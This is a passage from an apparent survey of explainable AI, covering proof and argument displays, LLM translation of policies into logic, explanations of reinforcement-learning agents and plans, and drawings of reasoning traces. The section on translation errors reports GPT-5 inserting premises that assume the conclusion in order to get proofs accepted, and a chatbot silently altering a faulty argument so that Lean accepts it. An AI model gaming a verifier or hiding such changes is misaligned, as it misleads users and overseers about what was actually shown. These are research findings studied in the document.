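In the first experiment, 16 students with basic knowledge of logic worked through medical proofs, which were shown as trees or text in a long or a short version. They rated the short proofs as easier, both as trees and as text. Experience with logic did not affect whether they found trees or text easier.

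A larger online experiment had 173 participants and used nonsense words, so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. Participants ranked trees as easier to understand than text, but answered questions about the proofs no better with trees. Letting people open and close steps in a version of Evonne did not help either. The average score was only 2.36 out of 12, so the questions may have been too hard to reveal a difference. The researchers then gave easier proofs to 108 people, who averaged 2.30 out of 6, and again found no advantage for either form.

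*STL* (2023) compared text, trees and raw formulas as ways of presenting formal specifications of how a system should behave. Participants tended to prefer text, the opposite of the earlier finding, but again performance did not differ significantly between the formats. A bank could reasonably let applicants choose a format, though it should not expect the choice to improve their understanding much.

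Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues did not compare showing a proof with showing only its premises, but they think that comparison might reveal a bigger difference. For C, showing only "clean record, low debt" might work as well as showing the whole tree.

### Arguments that others can attack

A proof takes its premises as given, but the premises are often what an applicant wants to dispute. Argumentation, a branch of symbolic AI, represents a decision as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, and works out which ones stand. Phan Minh Dung published the standard formal version in 1995. Suppose A's file contains three arguments:

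- a: Approve the loan, because income is sufficient.
- b: Do not approve it, because the record shows missed payments.
- c: The missed payments belong to another customer with the same name.

Here b attacks a, and c attacks b. Nothing attacks c, so c is accepted and b is defeated, which means a is accepted again. This matches the loan model, which would give A the loan if the record were corrected.

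In symbols, for any set S of arguments, let

F(S) = {x : every argument that attacks x has an attacker in S}

The program starts with the empty set and applies F until nothing changes. Here F(∅) = {c}, F({c}) = {a, c} and F({a, c}) = {a, c}, so the program accepts a and c. Suppose the bank then argues that the account number on the missed payments matches A's, and this new argument, d, attacks c. The result becomes {b, d}, and A is refused again. If c and d attacked each other, the set would stay empty, and a loan officer would have to settle the dispute.

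This is useful where people have a right to contest a decision, because A can see which argument to challenge. Attacking b by saying that income is very high would be pointless. A needs evidence against d, such as proof that somebody else opened the account.

Francesca Toni's group at Imperial College London has applied the same approach to decisions based on past cases. In a method that Kristijonas Čyras, Ken Satoh and Toni proposed in 2016, each past case is an argument for its outcome, and a more specific case attacks a more general one with a different outcome. Suppose the bank refuses by default, once approved someone with a clean record and sufficient income, and later refused someone who had both but also had an undisclosed loan. The approval attacks the default, and the later refusal attacks the approval. That refusal is irrelevant to a new applicant with a clean record, sufficient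 income and no undisclosed loan, so the new case attacks it and the approval stands. The bank can explain the decision by citing the earlier approval and pointing out that the new applicant has no undisclosed loan.

Čyras and colleagues judged in 2020 that explanations from reasoning systems mostly answered "why" and "why not", and seldom told users how to get a different result. Evaluations with ordinary users would also help. *In the Head of the Beholder* cites one evaluation of drawings of proofs in defeasible logic, a related approach in which one rule can override another. The participants were postgraduate students, so the evaluation is a poor guide to how loan applicants would cope with such drawings.

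An argument graph is faithful only if the system used it to make the decision. If an analyst looks at a neural network's decision and then writes plausible arguments for and against it, the graph is a post-hoc explanation and needs the same testing as any other.

### Translating text into logic

Most rules and arguments exist only as ordinary text, and writing them in logic by hand takes an expert. Language models can now do the translating. Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how it works:

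1. A company uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into variables and if-then rules.
2. When a customer asks the chatbot something, several language models each translate the question and the answer into premises and claims about those variables.
3. A solver checks the claims against the rules. "Valid" means that the rules prove the claims, "invalid" that the rules contradict them, and "satisfiable" that the answer depends on something not yet stated.

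Suppose B asks what a clean record would achieve, without mentioning income or debt, and the chatbot replies, "You will get the loan." The service labels this reply "satisfiable" and returns one scenario in which it is true, such as sufficient income, and one in which it is false, such as insufficient income and high debt. The chatbot can then ask B about income and debt before promising a loan.

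The solver's work is sound, but AWS warns that the translation into logic may contain errors. For example, the bank's policy might read, "We require a clean record and sufficient income or low debt." The bank means H and (I or D), but a language model could produce (H and I) or D, which accepts anyone with low debt, even without a clean record.

| What the chatbot tells the applicant | With the correct rule | With the wrong rule |
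|---|---|---|
| A: "A clean record would be enough" | valid | valid |
| A: "Paying off your debt would be enough" | invalid | **valid** |
| B: "A clean record would be enough" | invalid | invalid |
| B: "A clean record and low debt would be enough" | valid | valid |

The solver's proof in the second row contains no mistake. Low debt guarantees approval under the wrong rule, but the bank has a different rule, so A would pay off the debt for nothing. Three of the four answers are the same under both rules, so a bank that tried only those three would not notice that the rule was wrong.

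AWS offers several ways to catch errors in translating policies into logic. A report links each rule to numbered statements in the source document, so that someone who knows the policy but not the logic can compare them. The service can also generate scenarios for users to judge as possible or impossible. A loan officer who saw "bad record, low debt, approved" would spot the mistake. For customers' questions and answers, a confidence score gives the share of language models that produced equivalent translations. A high score does not guarantee that the translations are correct, since several models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

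Parts of a conversation may also have no matching variable in the policy. In an example from AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a student says they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The service might mark this valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The phrase will probably appear in the service's list of untranslated text, which someone has to check.

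AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service but did not describe how the company measured the 99% figure, which "up to" makes a best case. Even a correct "valid" result shows only why the answer follows from the policy, not how the chatbot produced it.

#### How often translations go wrong

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested two language models released in 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 303 logic problems written in English. The models had to translate the premises and prove or refute the conclusion in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. When a model wrote the translation and proof together, it usually reported failure rather than cheating to get a proof accepted, even when the instructions encouraged cheating.

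The researchers then had the models settle on a translation first and write the proof in a separate stage. GPT-5 added premises of its own 107 times in 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that the researchers analysed, 59 assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two stages reveals added premises, but it doesn't detect errors in the translation itself, which made up most of DeepSeek-R1's errors. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model that the researchers used as a judge missed the error.

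Harder material leads to different errors. A pilot study in *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning. A typical error is to drop a condition. For example, "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" is true only if the set contains at least one point, which a human reader takes for granted.

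One remedy, used in *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), is to have a language model translate a rule into several candidate formulas and a solver compute how they differ. For the loan policy, adding the condition "anyone with low debt must have a clean record" turns the wrong rule into the correct one. The bank can answer a question about that condition without reading either formula. In the paper's system, a language model answers such questions, so the final judgement is still unproven. The comparison also cannot reveal a mistake that every candidate shares.

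### Checking a proof and understanding it

A machine-checked proof can differ from the written explanation that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to write it in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the proof. The claim was true, but a user could easily have concluded that the faulty argument was right.

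Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest step in the Lean version needs five and reaches its bound by a different calculation. The Lean proof establishes the theorem without establishing that every step in the paper is correct, and the researchers take no position on whether every step is.

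For the Riemann hypothesis, there was at first no written proof to compare. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was released as 17 million lines of Lean code, with a four-page note but no paper.

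According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. There was still a risk that the proof was valid but proved the wrong statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers addressed this risk. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved. People therefore had to read only the statement, not the 17 million lines of proof. A bank that translates its lending policy into logic has no such library of vetted statements, so someone has to read every rule.

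None of this shows a mathematician why the hypothesis is true. Five days after the release, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that a complete human explanation was still missing. Readers had already begun to make partial ones. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated map that divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the code. It also traces the difficulty to a single hard estimate about sums over primes.

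According to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 76,000-line version appeared on 25 November and also passed computer checks. At 50 lines to a page, this version is about 1,500 pages long, down from 340,000. Specialists could conceivably read it all, but that would not guarantee that they understood the argument. The study for *Explorable Proofs* (2026) used more demanding tests on much smaller proofs. Readers had to work out which steps depended on which, use examples to check whether a premise was necessary, and put a scrambled proof back in order.

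## Explaining what an agent does over time

The loan model makes one decision from facts that are already fixed. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces when choosing the next one. Examples include a robot crossing a building and a program that plans deliveries. A user who asks why an agent did something may need to hear about the agent's goal, a reward that comes much later or a plan that only makes sense as a whole.

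Suppose the bank gives applicant B a planning program. B can spare 500 a month, has 1,500 in missed payments to clear and needs to reduce the debt by 4,000. The record counts as clean 24 months after B clears the missed payments. The program's plan is for B to clear them in the first three months and then pay off debt for eight, so that B can apply after month 27. B has to make both payments anyway, but clearing the missed payments first starts the 24-month wait sooner. A bar chart of attributions for the first step would not show this, because nothing about B's position in month 1 explains the order.

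### Splitting the expected reward into bars

Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. A common type of agent estimates the total future reward for each action a in its current situation s:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over what might happen. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives as r₄ adds 7.29 to the total. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest total.

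A single total doesn't show what the agent traded off. Reward decomposition divides the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate estimate for each type c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Suppose a robot at a junction has these estimates:

| Action | Goal | Risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +6 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | +9 | −6 | 3 |

The robot goes left. A user who saw only the totals might think that left was the better way to the goal. With one bar per type, the user can see that right was 3 points better for the goal but 5 points worse for risk.

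Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that the agent uses these estimates to choose its actions, whereas heat maps come from a separate calculation after training. The bars therefore show the predictions that the agent based its choice on, but those predictions can be wrong. The bars also don't show which events the agent is predicting, so a risk of −6 could mean a likely scratch or an unlikely crash.

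### An early test of bars and heat maps

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at each of 14 decision points, predicted which of four targets it would choose before seeing what it did. One group also saw heat maps of the game, another saw reward bars, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

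People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005; a difference this large would rarely arise by chance). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), but the evidence for heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

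The bars also exposed a fault in the agent, which predicted large penalties for harming friendly units even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned these estimates while still trying random actions, some of which hit friendly units. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars. Heat maps seemed to help people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when close to death, as 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen them.

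Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions, and no group improved during the session. At three decision points, people who saw both bars and heat maps predicted worst and people who saw neither predicted best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both tried to take account of everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. The extra time this group took was also more than the extra time for bars and the extra time for heat maps added together, which suggests that combining the two displays took additional effort.

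At four other decision points, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one. They simplified the game to control the experiment and warn that the results may not hold for more complex games.

### Short films of an agent's behaviour

Bars explain one choice at a time, but a user may want to know how an agent behaves in general. Nobody can watch thousands of hours of play, so a method called HIGHLIGHTS picks out short scenes. It runs the agent many times and scores the importance of each situation:

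I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A situation's score is the highest total among the available actions minus the lowest. The film shows the highest-scoring situations, with a few steps before and after each. The robot's junction scores 5 − 3 = 2. If turning right led to a staircase and had a total of −20, the junction would score 5 − (−20) = 25 and would probably appear in the film.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the scenes tend to show extreme behaviour, because a situation scores highly when one of the options is terrible. A robot that avoids staircases but wanders aimlessly along corridors could look excellent. *I Don't Think So* (2021) adds that films of two agents can look alike even if one is far more capable, because both may behave sensibly at the critical moments. It proposes instead showing situations in which the two agents would act differently.

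Septon and colleagues tested both films and reward bars. They trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane of a simulated motorway, and asked people which of two things each agent valued more. The motorway study had 127 participants, and a study with the game Pacman had 159. Reward bars improved people's answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS films did better than films of randomly chosen scenes in the Pacman study, but not in the motorway study.

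Combining bars with HIGHLIGHTS scenes was no better overall than combining bars with random scenes, but it may help when an agent's priorities are close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people shown bars with HIGHLIGHTS scenes were right 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random scenes and 26% for HIGHLIGHTS scenes alone. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the task may have favoured bars, which display an agent's priorities directly.

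A team of agents is harder to summarise. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) warns that showing each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately can mislead people about what the team does together. For example, two robots might each start by fetching the first box in 40% of runs, more often than they start with any other task, but never both in the same run. Showing their sequences separately would make them seem to compete for the box.

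### Do people learn what the agent is trying to do?

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Pacman agents to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked them to identify the agent's goal. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

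| Explanation | Correct answers | How well people thought they understood it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Film of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map for the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did better than guessing for all four goals only with the film. The predicted rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, which people could recognise because its rewards were negative. People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the film, but they were right about half as often with the sentence. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

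The film's success is harder to interpret than the others' failure, because the film showed what the agent went on to do and people may have worked out the goal by watching it play. The study had no group that watched ordinary footage, so it cannot show how much the choice of footage helped.

An agent's behaviour can be summarised in text instead of video. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, logged 50 runs of an agent, turned each observation and action into words and had a language model summarise the patterns. In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to a HIGHLIGHTS video, but those who read the summary were not significantly better at picking out the agent from three short clips than those who watched the video.

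Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model's input was only a log of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, not the network that chose the actions, so any reasons in the text were guesses based on behaviour. Experts rated the summaries' accuracy at 0.82 out of 1 on average. None of the experts who reviewed one summary agreed with its claim that the agent frequently checked for walls. A user who preferred the text for its reasons would have no way to spot such a mistake.

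Most papers in this field do not include a user study. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counted 238 papers on explaining these agents, of which 55 tested their method on people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games. Even the motorway study asked people to judge simulated scenes rather than ride in a car or take control from it. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what would help a passenger who has seconds to react.

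### Comparing the plan with the user's alternative

B's planning program works from a written description of the possible actions and their effects, and searches for a sequence that reaches the goal. The reasons for its plan are in that description and in the alternatives it rejected. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. About 90% were about why the plan did one thing rather than another. The most common type, with 75 questions, was about why a particular action was in the plan.

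Their system answers by trying the user's alternative:

1. The user asks, for example, "Why clear the missed payments before the debt, rather than after it?"
2. The system adds the user's alternative to the problem as a rule: debt first.
3. The same planner solves the new problem.
4. The system checks the new plan and shows it beside the old one, highlighting the differences.
5. The user can ask another question about either plan.

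| | Program's plan | B's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments cleared | month 3 | month 11 |
| Debt low enough | month 11 | month 8 |
| Record counts as clean | month 27 | month 35 |
| B can apply | after month 27 | after month 35 |

B can see that the alternative adds eight months, but has to work out the reason from the last two rows. In a second study by Krarup and colleagues, some participants asked for the rules behind the plan as well as a comparison.

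A planner can also satisfy the user's rule trivially. If B's rule only requires some debt payment to come first, the planner could pay 1 towards the debt and then continue as before. The system does not guarantee that the user's suggested action contributes to the goal.

The method works only if the planner can find a new plan in reasonable time. In tests with 840 randomly generated questions, the planner failed to find one within the time limit, usually three minutes, in 86 cases. The user would then not know whether the alternative was impossible or just hard to find. Sometimes the rule added by a question led to a better plan than the original, because planners often stop at a good solution without proving that it is the best. In one case the new plan took about 171 units of time instead of 256.

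The second study had 20 participants. Half saw the two plans with the differences highlighted, and the rest saw them without highlighting. The first group was more satisfied, with a median rating of "somewhat agree" instead of "neutral". The study did not test whether they understood the plan better.

#### When the goals conflict

Sometimes no plan can achieve everything the user wants. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so {dinner, match} is a smallest set of goals that cannot all be met. Dropping either goal corrects the conflict. Such conflicts and corrections are hitting sets of each other, as are sufficient reasons and minimal change sets for a loan decision.

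In their system, a language model translates the user's question into a formal query, a separate program computes the conflicts, and the language model puts the answer into words. The researchers compared this chat system with a menu of fixed questions and template answers. They asked 131 people to plan an afternoon with 19 possible goals, each worth points. The chat group rated the explanations as more helpful, but their plans did not score significantly higher, averaging 20.8 out of a possible 27 against 20.5 for the menu group.

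Within the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. That might be because the answers helped, or because more engaged people both asked more and planned better. In an earlier pilot, people with no experience of planning systems struggled to think of questions, so the chat offered suggestions. These accounted for 61.7% of the questions asked. The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. The researchers did not measure whether its summaries of the formal answers were correct, so a user could have received a wrong explanation of a correctly computed conflict.

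### Telling users only what they don't know

A plan can also seem strange because the user misunderstands the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has to carry a block to another room. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. The robot could topple if it moved with its arm out, but someone who doesn't know this would think tucking the arm was a waste of time.

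Model reconciliation compares the robot's description of the task with the user's and looks for the smallest correction that would make the robot's plan the best one from the user's point of view. In symbols, if π is the plan, M is the user's picture after the correction and C is the cost of a plan, the correction must satisfy

C(π, M) = the lowest cost of any plan in M

The robot's description and the user's picture differ in three ways:

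- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered torso.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

A user who learns only the first fact would come up with the same four steps as the robot, so the explanation can leave out the torso.

However, the smallest correction may stop working when the user learns more. If the user later learned that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan would seem to be missing a step. To prevent this, the robot could give the first and third facts at the start. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explanations that work now from longer ones that remain valid whatever else the user learns about the task.

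The method assumes that the system knows what the user believes and that the user can find the best plan as reliably as a computer. Neither assumption is likely to be true of most bank customers. The definition can also leave a reasonable question unanswered. If B thought that a record became clean on the day of the last missed payment, both orders would seem to take 11 months. The program's plan would look as good as any other, so no correction would be needed, but B might still wonder why the missed payments came first.

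There may also be several equally small corrections. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people find some more valuable than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

In a second paper titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) studied how people explain plans. Participants played a robot in a damaged building and had to justify its route to a teammate whose map was out of date. Twelve people were free to explain the route as they chose, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. When the researchers asked another 10 to use as little information as possible, most of their explanations contained only the differences that mattered for the route. People can evidently give the shorter explanation, but they may not see it as the natural way to explain.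 Many in the first group also added notes in their own words, which suggests that corrections to the map did not cover everything they wanted to say.

### Turning an agent's log into an account

After an agent has finished, someone may want to know what it did and in what order. Most programs can keep a log, but a raw log is long and technical. *Towards a Multi-Level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that turns logs into sentences. The prototype works with agents whose code contains explicit beliefs, desires (the goals they could pursue) and intentions (the goals they have committed to).

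The framework has three levels of detail. For an agent that controls air conditioning, a developer might read that the program added the belief "temperature 31" and selected a cooling plan. A designer might read, "I believe the room is hot, and I committed to cooling it." The person in the room might read, "The air conditioning came on because the room was hot." Each level leaves out steps from the one before it, so a user who doubts the short version can look at a longer one. The first-person wording may make the explanation easier to follow, but it could also lead people to think the agent understands more than it does.

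A log could also partly explain what a language-model agent does when it searches files or books flights, because it can record each tool the agent used and what the tool returned. The agent's reasons are harder to recover. The programs that Yan and colleagues work with store their intentions as data and act on them, so users can check a sentence about an intention against the log. A language model's stated intentions are generated text and may not match what led to its actions.

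## Displaying a language model's written reasoning

A language model's stated reasons are often the only explanation a user has, and there can be far too many of them. Felder and Miller cite one small model that wrote an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per maths question. Much of this text revisits earlier work. When asked how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422, the model in their own experiment used 88% of the steps in its reasoning trace to go back over its work.

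In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users. Several complained that reasoning traces were long and repetitive, and that they couldn't tell which earlier statements a conclusion was based on. As of March 2026, the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users only a summary of the trace, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the trace itself. A display built from a summary cannot include steps that the company left out.

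### Turning a trace into a drawing

Suppose applicant A asks the bank's chatbot whether paying off the debt would be enough to get the loan. The language model writes seven steps before it answers.

| Step | Text | Phase | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A has a bad record, sufficient income and high debt. | setting up | A's question |
| 2 | The bank requires a clean record, and also either sufficient income or low debt. | setting up | bank policy |
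| 3 | Paying off the debt would meet the second requirement. | first attempt | 2 |
| 4 | So the bank would approve. | first attempt | 3 |
| 5 | Wait, A's income already meets the second requirement. | checking | 1, 2 |
| 6 | The record would still be bad, so A would fail the first requirement. | checking | 1, 2 |
| 7 | So the bank would still refuse. | final answer | 2, 6 |

The language model writes only the text. Software adds the rest, usually with the help of a second language model:

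1. It cuts the trace into steps. Felder and Miller's system, ReTrace, cuts at line breaks, while Chen and colleagues' system, ReasonDiag, cuts at the end of each sentence.
2. The second model labels each step or group of steps. ReTrace uses four phases like those in the table, with finer labels inside them, such as "try alternative".
3. The second model writes a short summary of each group.
4. If the display is to show how steps depend on each other, the second model also lists the earlier steps that each one rests on.
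5. An ordinary program draws the result and attaches the original sentences.

In ReTrace, the second model returns only step numbers, labels and summaries. The program then uses the numbers to put the original sentences back, so the second model cannot reword them.

ReTrace can draw the phases as a timeline or as nested blocks. The timeline runs from left to right, and the width of each phase is proportional to its number of steps, so A's final answer would take up a seventh of the line. A short but decisive phase may be too narrow to click easily. The nested blocks give every phase a box of the same size, which opens to show smaller boxes and then the original text. Equal boxes can make a phase of one step look as important as a phase of ninety.

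A tree groups the steps by topic instead. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a system that draws the tree while the model is still writing. Hippo pauses when it needs information from the user, who can also edit or delete any part of the tree before the model gives its final answer. If step 1 wrongly gave A a bad record, A could correct it there. In a study with 16 people, participants reported more control over the reasoning, and more awareness of its assumptions, than with a simpler editable display. These self-reports don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

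An argument map shows which statements support a conclusion and which count against it. In A's case, the conclusion would be "the bank would still refuse", supported by "the record would still be bad". "The bank would approve" would appear as a rejected alternative. The map makes the argument easier to inspect but leaves out the order of the steps, so A could no longer see that the model first reached the wrong answer.

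### Mistakes that the second model adds

Felder and Miller acknowledge that the second model may misinterpret the trace. Their example contains some doubtful labels. A girl wants a $100 wallet, has $50, and will get $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents. The first model works out that she needs another $5, then repeats the calculation and gets the same figures. The second model labels this "Correction", although nothing needed correcting and ReTrace has a separate label for checking earlier work without making progress.

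According to the summary, the first model "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods". One of these methods is the same sum written as an equation. The answer is right, but a user who read only the summary would think the model had checked it more thoroughly than it had. ReTrace links each summary to the original steps, but this helps only if the user opens them.

In *GRAPHIONALE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two people check 180 argument maps generated by the language model GPT-5.4. Only five had structural faults, in each case too many connecting lines. Of the 120 maps supporting correct answers, 15 contained redundant steps and 10 included claims about a picture that the checkers couldn't verify. The researchers had already revised their instructions to the model in response to earlier faults, so unrevised instructions would probably produce more of them.

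The links between steps are another source of error. The linking method that ReasonDiag uses found 90% of the links in an earlier test. Even a link that looks obvious may not be one the model used. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, found that people identified which earlier step had influenced a later one only 29% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

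### Following a long trace

Felder and Miller tested ReTrace on 18 people recruited through a university mailing list. Each person read three traces from DeepSeek-R1, one as raw text, one as a timeline and one as nested blocks. The problems were a sum, a reading exercise and a logic puzzle.

Participants summarised the model's strategy, and two researchers scored the summaries from 0 to 2 without knowing which display each person had used. The median score was 1.5 with either drawing and 1.0 with raw text. Participants also estimated what share of the trace the model had spent on checking. The median error was 0.3 percentage points with the drawings and 14.6 with raw text. Both drawings displayed this share directly, so the smaller error is weak evidence of better understanding.

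The nested blocks reduced people's reported workload from a median of 20.5 out of 100 with raw text to 12.5. The timeline's median was 15, but that difference from raw text was not statistically significant. Neither drawing made people significantly faster. People judged whether the final answer was correct about equally well in all three formats, with 17 of 18 right using raw text, 17 using the blocks and 16 using the timeline. The problems were probably too easy to reveal a difference.

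The timeline did worst when participants had to find the step at which the model became confident. Eight people found it with the timeline, 11 with raw text and 13 with the blocks. Four people using the drawings picked a much earlier step, and one explained that the model had already solved the problem in its second phase, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous question.

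### Catching a planted mistake

Users who rely on an answer also need to notice when the reasoning goes wrong. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, with 125 undergraduates and school maths problems. Each student saw ten worked solutions in one of four formats and had to say whether each was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

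One problem was to find the area of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In the graph format, boxes hold the quantities, and lines show the operations that connect them. The correct solution converts 10 tiles to 5 feet and 20 tiles to 10 feet, then multiplies these to get 50 square feet. A planted mistake might be to add 5 and 10 instead.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average seconds per problem |
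|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures. The time differences between individual formats could be due to chance.

The percentages of correct verdicts are weaker evidence than the figures for finding the faulty step. Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. An interactive format could therefore have raised the score just by making students more suspicious, but suspicion alone wouldn't have helped them identify which step was wrong.

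It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributed. The interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the key numbers and gave each quantity its own colour. The graph and the interactive text also let students go through the solution one step at a time. The plain text had none of these features. The graph had the highest scores, but its lead over the other interactive formats was not significant. Adding the same features to ordinary text might provide most of the benefit.

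The solutions had only four to seven steps, so the experiment does not show whether a graph would help with a trace of several hundred.

### Graphs of verbal and visual puzzles

Wang and colleagues compared graphs and text more closely. Their system, Graphionale, takes a question and an answer, has GPT-5.4 write an argument for that answer, and presents the argument as a map or as text with headings and bullet points. Because GPT-5.4 writes the argument for an existing answer, not as a trace while reaching one, the experiment tests only how to present reasons.

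The study had 204 participants in four groups. Two groups solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues. The other two solved visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. For each kind of puzzle, one group saw maps and the other saw text. For each of 15 questions, participants answered on their own, read the argument and then gave a final answer. Five of the arguments supported a wrong answer.

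The table shows how the results with maps differed from those with text.

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong answer (over-reliance) | −14.4 points | no significant difference |
| Replacing a wrong answer with the right one | +12.7 points | −23.3 points |
| Rejecting a right answer (under-reliance) | no significant difference | +18.6 points |
| Satisfaction, on a 7-point scale | −0.76 | +0.74 |
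| Mental effort, on a 7-point scale | +0.53 | +0.94 |

On hard verbal puzzles, maps reduced over-reliance by 19.9 points and raised error correction by 18.2 points. They had no reliable benefit on easy ones. In an exploratory analysis, over-reliance fell clearly only among participants who enjoyed effortful thinking more. This difference is plausible because people have to inspect a map to notice a weak step in it.

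People who used maps for verbal puzzles were less satisfied, perhaps partly because the maps helped them notice errors in the system's reasoning. One participant stopped trusting the system after spotting such an error. Others complained about the number of branches.

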